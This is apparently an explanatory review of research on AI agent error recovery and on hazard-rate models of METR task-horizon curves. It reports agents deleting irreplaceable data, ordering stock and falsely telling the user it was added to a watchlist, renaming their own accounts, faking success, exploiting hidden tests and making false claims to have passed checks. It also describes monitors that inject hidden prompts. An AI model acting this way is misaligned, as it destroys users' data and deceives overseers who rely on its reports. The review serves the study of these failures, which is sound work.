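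The notes included advice, such as that repeating the call should work, so much of the gain reflects models following advice rather than diagnosing errors themselves. The evidence from real work is thin. The 30 failure points came from six coding sessions and form only 19 independent groups, because some came from the same message. The coding-agent test covered only six tasks and two models. None of the 13 models was a leading one, so the effect could be smaller in agents such as Claude Code or Codex with current models. Still, a difference of this size from moving the same text means that a low recovery rate can be partly the scaffold's fault.

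### Unseen errors in long runs

The studies with inserted faults use short tasks. For longer tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis tasks. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Some of these runs make up TRAVERSE, a benchmark for models that look for errors in agent runs.

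Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A decision counted as a mistake if it changed the state of the task, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led away from any path to a solution. Later steps could still make up for it. Two annotators working independently agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77) and where it was (0.73). Language models then judged whether the agent's later reasoning acknowledged the mistake.

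Of the runs that contained a mistake, 30.5% still solved the task, close to the 27% implied by the earlier Terminal-Bench counts. In 38.5% of them, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When an agent did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

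Errors also clustered. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference could come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to be wrong, but a wrong step often leads to more. The constant error rate in the horizon formulas is therefore a simplification.

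Rahman and colleagues argue that the main problem in long tasks is how seldom agents notice and reverse their first mistake, rather than how many mistakes they make. Their counts show that agents miss many mistakes, but not that the number of mistakes matters less. The study didn't compare the same agents on short and long versions of a task, and the horizon formula gives equal weight to the error rate and the share of errors left uncorrected. Also, about 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, self-detection and differences between domains "directional" because those samples are smaller.

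An agent can make an irreversible error without seeing any error message. In one run, the disk was full, and the agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of computation. The deletion succeeded, so it produced no error message, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. A warning afterwards would not have helped, because the data was already gone. An audit found 65 similar unsafe actions in the collection, 75% of which could not be undone. The total is uncertain because the two models that judged these actions disagreed more on this question than on others.

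When the environment gives no sign of an error, another model might detect it. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, and the best identified the exact step in 26.8% of SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of Terminal-Bench runs. They then trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 labeled runs. Scout found mistakes more accurately than the larger models, and the researchers used it to choose among several finished attempts at each task.

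| Benchmark | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The Terminal-Bench gain is seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, the single-attempt figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in one attempt, and the gain over that is just over one percentage point. Scout judged only complete runs, so the gains come from resampling with a better verdict. It remains untested whether an agent would correct its errors if Scout pointed them out during a run.

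### Software and tasks with weaker feedback

Software gives an agent unusually good feedback. Tests often finish in seconds and are easy to rerun, and compiler messages can identify the faulty line. With version control, the agent can undo most changes to the code. In the SWE-bench runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, 76% of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed in their own reasoning, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks, which the researchers attribute to failing tests and error messages. The agents on Terminal-Bench usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

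Feedback is a plausible explanation for this contrast but not the only one. Terminal-Bench tasks also return command output, and they may have been harder for these agents. The two sets of runs also used different mixes of models and scaffolds. And coding tasks don't always give an early sign of an error. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the median first sign came about nine steps after the median decisive error.

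When the quality of a result is a matter of judgment, it can be hard to produce a reliable sign of error. In the Figma tasks, a page can compile and still ignore the design. All three agents scored lowest on extracting the design's colors, fonts and spacing, which no compiler checks, with scores between 1.7 and 2.9 on a five-point scale. Gupta and Chandwani also found that language models' ratings of individual runs agreed with a human expert's at close to chance level, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished pages. An agent that relied on such a model for feedback would often correct the wrong things.

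The scientific runs averaged only 10 steps, but Rahman and colleagues report that the agents both missed their mistakes and failed to fix them. Agents most often faked success in open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check. This agrees with METR's observation that agents struggle without clear feedback loops, although 102 scientific runs are weak evidence about science in general.

None of these experiments varied the delay before feedback arrived. Later feedback should make repairs longer because the agent has more work to redo, and the earlier formula for the work a repair takes would then apply.

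## What makes a repair succeed or fail

Once an agent has noticed an error, it has to find the cause, choose a different action, undo whatever the error changed, and confirm that the fix worked. The agent that repaired the working-days function did all four. If it had fixed the loop but kept its first repair, which added one to the total, the function would have counted six days from Monday to Friday.

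An agent with an independent 85% chance of getting each of these steps right repairs only 52% of the errors it notices. This 52% is f in the earlier formula r = d × f.

### Finding the cause

The agent's first repair of the working-days function treated a symptom. Agents can work on the wrong cause for a long time, as they did after lock-in in many of the failed Terminal-Bench runs.

A mistaken belief can also survive a change of plan. In 34 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents attempted a correction, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these attempts removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the agents fell into the same loop in another form. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents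 acted on it in only seven.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't help if the cause of the error is already present in that state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and that a restored agent would have repeated the error. They based these judgments on the records and did not rerun the agents.

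### Choosing a different action

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench with a coding scaffold that rejected edits that failed a syntax check. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. If the 90.5% figure describes fresh attempts, about 78% of edits passed the first time.

The drop could mean that failure made the next attempt worse, or that the edits that failed were harder to begin with. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, of which 75 are easy and pass 95% of the time on every try, and 25 are hard and pass 25% of the time. About 78 pass on the first try, and most of those that fail are hard. The second try therefore succeeds only 37% of the time, even though failing hasn't changed any edit's chance of passing. Of the edits that failed the first try, 53% have passed after two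 more tries and 65% after three. The SWE-agent figure lies between these, so differences in difficulty could explain the whole drop.

To test whether failure itself does harm, researchers have to keep the decision the same and change only the record of the failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, did this with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. Each test item fixed one moment in a simulated office task, with a goal, any successful steps so far, and one wrong tool call, such as a call with a missing argument. Gumaan calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that call before the attempt, and again once the call and its error message were in the conversation. The corrective gain is the difference between the two:

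G = log P(failed call | before the attempt) − log P(failed call | after the failure)

A useful failure record should make G positive, but G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4 in natural logarithms. That is about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely on average. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 6% to 54%.

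If the models always picked the most likely next token, they would have written the failed call again word for word in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models would have repeated it in 27 to 43% of cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B in 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B in none.

A failure record shows the model the text of the call, which it can copy, and also shows that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The change from no attempt to the neutral reply measures copying, and the change from the neutral reply to the error message measures the effect of reading that the call failed.

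Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message should have made the failed call less likely, but it made it slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second experiment, three of the models saw faulty programs with real Python error messages. These messages made the failed program a little less likely, but the copying effect was typically about 60 times as large. Sinha and colleagues measured a similar effect of errors in a model's own record in closed tasks, called self-conditioning.

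Recording a failed call made the agent more likely to repeat it, and recording the same failure twice increased the likelihood further. The length of the error message hardly mattered. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect, and a note stating only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. Most of the effect therefore came from the text of the call, whatever the error message contained.

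Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, again always choosing the most likely token.

| What the agent saw after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the failure instead of the call | 16% | 33% |
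| Nothing, because the scaffold deleted the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure from the context led to the most repetition. It returned the model to the point where it had made the wrong call, and without any randomness it made the same call again. Li and Li's fresh proof attempts did well because they varied. An agent that starts over needs some source of variation, such as random sampling or new information.

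Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. One passage in the paper states that the description raised task success, but the results table shows that it fell. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It wrapped the number in a function, which the tool rejected, and it made the same call five times. When exact repeats were blocked, it kept the faulty argument and varied the call by adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

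Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models because they copied less, while their response to the error message did not improve. A line fitted through the six models tested reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan did not test models larger than these six and argues against relying on the estimate.

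Some evidence suggests that larger models have the same problem. Li and Li's 27-billion-parameter model also copied some of its failed proofs, and moving the error message helped Woo and colleagues' models of up to 70 billion parameters. Much larger models also get stuck in loops. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, classified runs of coding agents at Meta and found loops in 2.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% of runs with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. These loops may have causes other than copying, and nobody seems to have repeated Gumaan's measurement on a leading model.

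### Undoing the damage

An agent's error can leave behind a wrong file, a payment or a change to someone's account. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether agents could reverse such changes. Ten open-weight models attempted tasks from three benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; BFCL, in which the agent changes application data through function calls; and AppWorld, which simulates personal apps. The researchers then selected 129 points in these attempts at which a model had just made a mistake. In one kind of case, the agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message.

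Twelve models then resumed from these points, with the conversation and the wrong state restored, so most runs tested whether a model could fix another model's mistake. Ten were open-weight models. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, resumed only from the 75 points in τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran each of its points under four conditions, with increasing amounts of help. The table shows totals for 1,437 runs per condition.

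| Help | Error corrected at the end | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) |
| The same, with the location of the mistake | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| The same, with guidance on how to repair it | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) |

A complete recovery also required the agent to finish the task without damaging protected data and, in tasks with a user, to tell the user about the mistake. Most models did not repair the error even when told that it had occurred and where. GPT-6.1-sol did best, correcting 21% of errors without help, 27% when given the location and 43% when given repair guidance.

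Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix for each error. They demonstrated one for 57 errors, proved that none existed for 15, and could not determine whether the other 57 had one. No run corrected any of the 15, but these don't explain the low correction rates. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were never corrected by any model in any condition. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% with guidance and 43% without, but no other model corrected more than 38% with guidance.

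Some agents made the damage worse. In 26% of τ²-bench runs on errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b left the error uncorrected and made another change to the affected line or account. When it had repair guidance, it told the user about the mistake in 61% of runs on these errors but corrected none of the errors.

An error can be irreversible as soon as it happens. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL runs state by state. In 9 of them, repair became impossible at the wrong action, in 14 it stayed possible to the end, and 7 were unclear. In one of the 9, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it ordered a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The software could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Counting this as irreparable is strict, since a user might well consider a cancelled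 order repaired. A clearer case is a deleted file with no backup, like the weeks of computation an agent destroyed in one of Rahman and colleagues' runs.

Returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo its changes to the environment. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would have cleared its mistaken belief, but the account would still have had the wrong name. A restored agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

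Irreversible errors limit the task horizon in the same way as unnoticed ones. If 5% of the errors that would ruin a run are irreversible, recovery can lengthen the horizon at most 20-fold. We can't estimate the real share from the 9 of 30 runs above because the researchers selected those runs for their errors. An agent can reduce the share by testing risky actions on a copy or making a backup before it acts.

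### Repairs that come undone

An agent can also undo its own repair later in the run. Among the runs with repair guidance in SecondChance, 168 corrected the error, and 18 of these (11%) later undid the correction. Most of the reversals came from BFCL (13 in 84 runs). In the ten reversals with open-weight models, the agents had taken actions the user did not request, and nine of those runs ended with the error uncorrected.

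In a separate control by Dokme and colleagues on 18 BFCL errors, software, not the agent, made the correction and added it to the conversation, and ten open-weight models continued from there. Task success was 44.4 percentage points higher than in runs that continued from the wrong state without help, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60 points. The agents still undid the correction in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with it undone.

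The 44 points measure how much leaving an error in place lowers the score, and much of that effect comes from the scoring method. BFCL compares the application data with a reference after every request from the error onward, so an uncorrected error usually makes the task fail whatever else the agent does. The control also changed the data and the conversation, so the gain could partly come from the model seeing a correction in its history.

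To test whether damage remains after a full repair, one would compare the corrected runs with runs that never contained the error. Dokme and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison using the same models' attempts from the start of the task, which succeeded 10.6 points less often than the corrected runs, with an interval from 25.3 points less to 2.0 points more. This gives no sign of lasting harm, but the corrected runs began partway through the task and had less left to do. The result also applies only to a complete repair made by the software, and an agent's own repair may be partial.

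Agents often corrected an error but did not finish the rest of the task. Of the 72 BFCL runs that ended with the error corrected after repair guidance, 35 did not complete the task. When the guidance included the exact calls needed, the correction rate on the 18 errors rose by another 14.4 points, but the rate of complete recovery rose by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Confirming the fix

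An agent that checks its repair may only be checking that the symptom is gone. The agent with the working-days function could have made the failing test pass by returning five for the test's dates or by changing the test, and the function would still have been wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits against hidden tests were a more elaborate way to satisfy a check. The false claims of success on Terminal-Bench show that agents may also claim to have passed checks they did not pass.

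Checks by another agent have the same weakness if they don't examine the evidence. In one failed run that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had to find gyms. The verifying agent noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A benchmark's final check can miss an unrepaired error. In SecondChance, 84 of the resumed AppWorld runs passed the task's tests, but 40 of them still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. A developer who trained or evaluated an agent on those tests alone would count those 40 runs as successes.

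### Running out of budget

Each retry uses up limited steps, tokens or time. By the earlier formula, repairs can make up most of a run when errors are frequent or repairs are long. Dokme and colleagues counted the model calls agents used per complete recovery, including calls in failed attempts, on the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls, Gemma-4-31B 27 and Llama-3.3-70B 415. A typical Llama run took only 9 calls, so its figure is high mostly because few of its runs ended in a complete recovery.

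Failure analyses often count running out of budget as a cause of failure, which can be misleading. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, studied 32 failed runs of a GPT-4 agent on short programming problems and attributed 18 of them to reaching the iteration limit without progress. But Joshi had set the limit at 1, 2, 5 or 10 iterations. An agent with one iteration has almost no chance to correct anything, so the 18 failures partly reflect the limits Joshi chose. Finding out how many such runs were recoverable would require letting them continue with a larger budget.

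### Prompting from outside

A scaffold can monitor a run and intervene when the agent goes wrong. Nanda and colleagues built a system at Meta in which a language model reads a coding agent's run at regular intervals. If the model finds a known type of misbehavior, it adds instructions to the conversation that are hidden from the human user. The researchers collected 10,554 runs with at least one intervention. A language model then judged from the 15 steps after an intervention whether the agent had stopped the misbehavior and made progress.

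| Misbehavior | Recovered, runs with one intervention | Recovered, runs with several | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive loops | 94% | 74% | 80% |
| Repeatedly failed tool calls | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Departures from the user's instructions | 88% | 79% | 83% |

Prompting fixed failed tool calls more consistently than other failures. The prompt can be specific, as in one run where the system told the agent to run a setup script before the tests. Agents often stopped looping after one prompt, but 71% of the runs with loops needed several interventions. In a hand-labeled sample of runs that did not recover, the agent had ignored the instructions in 37%, stopped too early in 22%, and hit faults in the tools or programming environment in 19%. Difficult merge conflicts, where two sets of code changes clash, accounted for 11%.

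These rates overstate what the prompts achieved. The judgment covers only the next 15 steps, not whether the agent completed the task. Some agents would also have recovered without a prompt, and Nanda and colleagues noticed cases where the agent had already recovered before the prompt arrived. In a test with a comparison group, the system found misbehavior in 15.1% of its checks when it could intervene and in 18.6% when it could only watch, a reduction of about a fifth. In a separate 15-day trial, the system lowered the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often.

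SecondChance and Wink both suggest that agents benefit most from being told what to do next. In SecondChance, telling agents only that they had made an error changed little, while repair guidance raised the correction rate about fivefold. Wink's prompts also gave specific instructions, but Nanda and colleagues did not compare them with a plain warning.

A recovery that follows such a prompt is the joint result of the agent and its observer. It can lengthen the combined system's horizon, but it should not count toward the model's own recovery rate. To estimate that rate, the same judge would have to assess runs in which the observer detected a misbehavior but did not intervene, and Nanda and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

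## What success curves can and cannot show about recovery

Counting corrections in transcripts is slow, and METR's success curves already cover many models, so several researchers have tried to use the shape of these curves to infer how agents cope with errors. They focus on the hazard, which is the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail next. The hazard would fall if agents became better at avoiding or repairing errors as a task went on.

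METR's data don't record when a run went wrong, so researchers have to infer the hazard by comparing different tasks, and they express it per minute of human work.

### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute. Its success rate on a task that takes a human *t* minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where *h* is both its half-life and its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

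Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He made no formal statistical comparison. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The match is poorer across METR's models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with about three times shorter under a constant hazard.

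Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a task consists of many subtasks in sequence, all of which must succeed. His further suggestion, that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, does not follow from the fit, because the hazard per step, q(1 − r), is constant whenever the error rate q and the recovery rate r are constant. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten has the same success curve as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

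The success curve stays close to exponential even when repairs are slow. In the clean-and-contaminated example of Wang, Wen and colleagues, the agent eventually corrects 83% of its errors. Its hazard rises to about 0.45% per step over the first ten steps and then stays close to that level. An exponential can therefore fit the curve well at any recovery rate r. Inferring r from the hazard also requires the error rate, which the success curve doesn't contain.

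### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls with time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 0.6 the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

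Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people do this better, since someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. More capable models had a longer time scale λ but not a lower κ. He warned that the data are limited, that the two parameters are correlated, and that METR's data barely distinguish a task's length from its difficulty.

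These results changed Ord's mind. In February, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He noted that the κ values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years, while λ accounts for the growth in METR's horizons. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower κ would explain this, but the model's estimated κ was similar to the others'.

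Recovery can improve without changing κ. If an agent repaired a larger share of its errors throughout a task, its hazard would fall by the same factor at every point, which would increase λ and leave κ unchanged. κ would change only if the rate of unrepaired errors changed by a different factor early in the task than late in it. It therefore does not measure the recovery rate, even if the Weibull curve correctly describes what happens within a task.

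The data also don't favor the Weibull curve over METR's. Hamilton compared the two for 14 models, and each fitted better for seven. In a March note, METR (2026) tested alternatives by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic did similarly well. On mathematical programming problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential decay and METR's method ranked models in very similar order.

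The table shows three curves that share a 50% horizon of two hours. They differ most at task lengths far from that horizon. METR's curve has the slope from the earlier example, β = 0.86.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.86 | 24 minutes | 34 seconds | 23% |

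Ord reports a larger gap for curves fitted to METR's data, where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR considers them impossible to fit with its tasks. Measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them, but METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

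A few failures on easy tasks can also change the whole curve. Leading models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the slope METR fits shallower. When METR replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A slope this sensitive to failures on easy tasks is hard to treat as evidence of how agents recover in long ones.

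### The human curve

People's success rates also fall with task length, but much more slowly than they would under a constant hazard. Ord noted in 2025 that people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. He wrote that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but he mistakenly halved the success rate each time the task length doubled. A constant hazard halves it every 1.5 hours, which gives 0.4% at 12 hours, so the gap is much larger than he stated.

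Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting subtasks that went wrong earlier. He also suggested that the curve may mix people of different ability. Suppose half of the people have a half-life of 10 hours, the other half have a half-life of 27 minutes, and nobody's hazard changes during a task. Together they succeed on 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through these two points has a κ of 0.38, almost exactly Hamilton's value for people, even though nobody in the example gets better at recovering as a task goes on.

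General skill alone probably doesn't explain a 22-fold difference in half-life, since METR's participants were professionals with about five years of experience on average. Knowledge of the particular field may vary more, and tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Some human failures may have little to do with errors. On the longer task collections, Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR excluded the failed attempts from its task times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

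The human curve averages over both people and tasks, while each model's curve averages only over tasks, so we should expect a lower κ for people even if they recovered as well as the models. People may still recover better, but the curves are weak evidence for it, and nobody seems to have counted errors and corrections in the human attempts.

### Easy and hard tasks

The same averaging affects the agents' curves when tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on easy tasks and 27 minutes on hard ones, its success curve falls steeply at first, because the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes come from easy ones. The hazard seems to fall although it never changes within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

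Real tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. The model puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes if every task has the typical difficulty for its length, but at 0.8 minutes if difficulty varies as widely as the model estimates. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of this spread is noise in the human completion times, especially where METR had only an estimate. In that case, real difficulty would vary less than the model estimates, but the noise would still distort the curve.

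METR's choice of tasks also distorts success curves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of these tasks for AI models hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while at other lengths it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. A success curve is therefore nearly flat across this range, which would look like a very low hazard. Because the flatness comes from the tasks, it is not evidence about whether agents recover better after the second minute.

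Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. (This is a single-author paper, separate from the studies by Zhao, Guo and colleagues and Zhao, Li and colleagues.) Zhao gives each task its own level of difficulty, Z, and writes the chance of completing it as

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Here *s* is a time scale and k describes the shape within a task, as κ does for the whole curve. Zhao proved that any k of at least β produces METR's curve exactly if Z has a suitable distribution. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and all three would produce the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

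A Weibull fit also gives only a lower bound, so a κ of 0.6 shows that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for leading models. Only a curve with β above 1 would rule out a constant hazard, which requires an 80% horizon more than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

### What a second run adds

Running each task twice shows whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them, which the success rate alone does not show. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others. Its chance of succeeding twice on a randomly chosen task is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. For a given success rate, the more often two runs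 of the same task have the same outcome, the more the chance of success varies between tasks.

Zhao uses this in four steps:

1. For each task with n runs and y successes, calculate y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)), the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. With six successes in eight runs it is 30/56, or 54%.
2. Plot this share against human time. The result is a second curve, for the chance of succeeding twice.
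3. Compare it with the single-run curve. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k), which equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same Z.
4. Measure the horizontal distance between the two curves, which gives k.

Two runs of a one-hour task involve as much work as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard is constant, they are equally hard to complete. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so two one-hour runs are easier than a single two-hour run. A falling hazard makes them harder. For an agent with a two-hour horizon for single runs and β = 0.8, the possibilities look like this:

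| Hazard within a task | k | Horizon for succeeding twice |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Rises | 2 | 85 minutes |

### Results from METR's runs

Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each model had the same success rate on all tasks of the same length, about 60% of METR's sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

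Zhao estimated 1/k for the models in METR's two public releases, the original suite (TH1.0) and the enlarged one (TH1.1). This quantity is above 1 if the hazard falls and below 1 if it rises. No model in either release had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard, but notes that this does not prove the hazard isn't falling.

For leading models, those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, the intervals often lay entirely below 1. The original release has five such models and the enlarged one has ten, although some checks had too little data to include all of them. The table counts the models whose interval indicated a rising hazard.

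| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from runs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of 1/k from all pairs was 0.53 (interval 0.29 to 0.93). At that estimate, its horizon for succeeding twice would be about 1.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon, compared with 2 times shorter under a constant hazard. Pairs from different batches gave a similar estimate, 0.57, but the interval extended just past 1, the value for a constant hazard.

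The estimates also affect how much an agent gains from better recovery. In Zhao's model, requiring two successes is equivalent to doubling the rate of unrepaired errors on every task, so halving that rate would lengthen the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1/k). Zhao does not calculate this, but the ten leading models in TH1.1 have estimates of 1/k between 0.36 and 0.74, which give factors of 1.3 to 1.7. The constant-hazard formula gives 2. Better recovery extends the horizon less than that formula implies because some tasks are so hard for an agent that it would still fail most of them with half as many unrepaired errors.

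### Reasons for caution

A value of k above 1 means that the hazard rises during a task only if a task of *t* minutes behaves like the first *t* minutes of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, so they can't test this assumption. Without it, k above 1 means only that the risk of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a task takes a human. Errors that lead to further errors would produce this pattern, but so would long tasks that are harder from the first minute because they require knowledge or planning that short ones don't.

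The result for the enlarged suite depends on how the human times were obtained. When the analysis was restricted to tasks with measured times, or to tasks with estimated times, no leading model had an interval entirely below 1. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all eligible models, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for the whole suite, 0.78 for the timed tasks and 0.98 for the estimated ones. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining two kinds of task.

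Many of the human task times are also unreliable. METR has measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and says 80% of its time estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 for the hard one. Random noise in the times would push hazard estimates toward a falling hazard, which makes Zhao's finding conservative in that respect. Systematic errors could push the hazard estimates either way.

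The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If several runs failed because of the same server fault, they would agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and k would come out too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, which started more than an hour apart. A direct test found no shared faults, but in simulations where runs of the same batch had a correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time. Using pairs from different batches also doesn't rule out faults that persist across batches, such as a broken tool.

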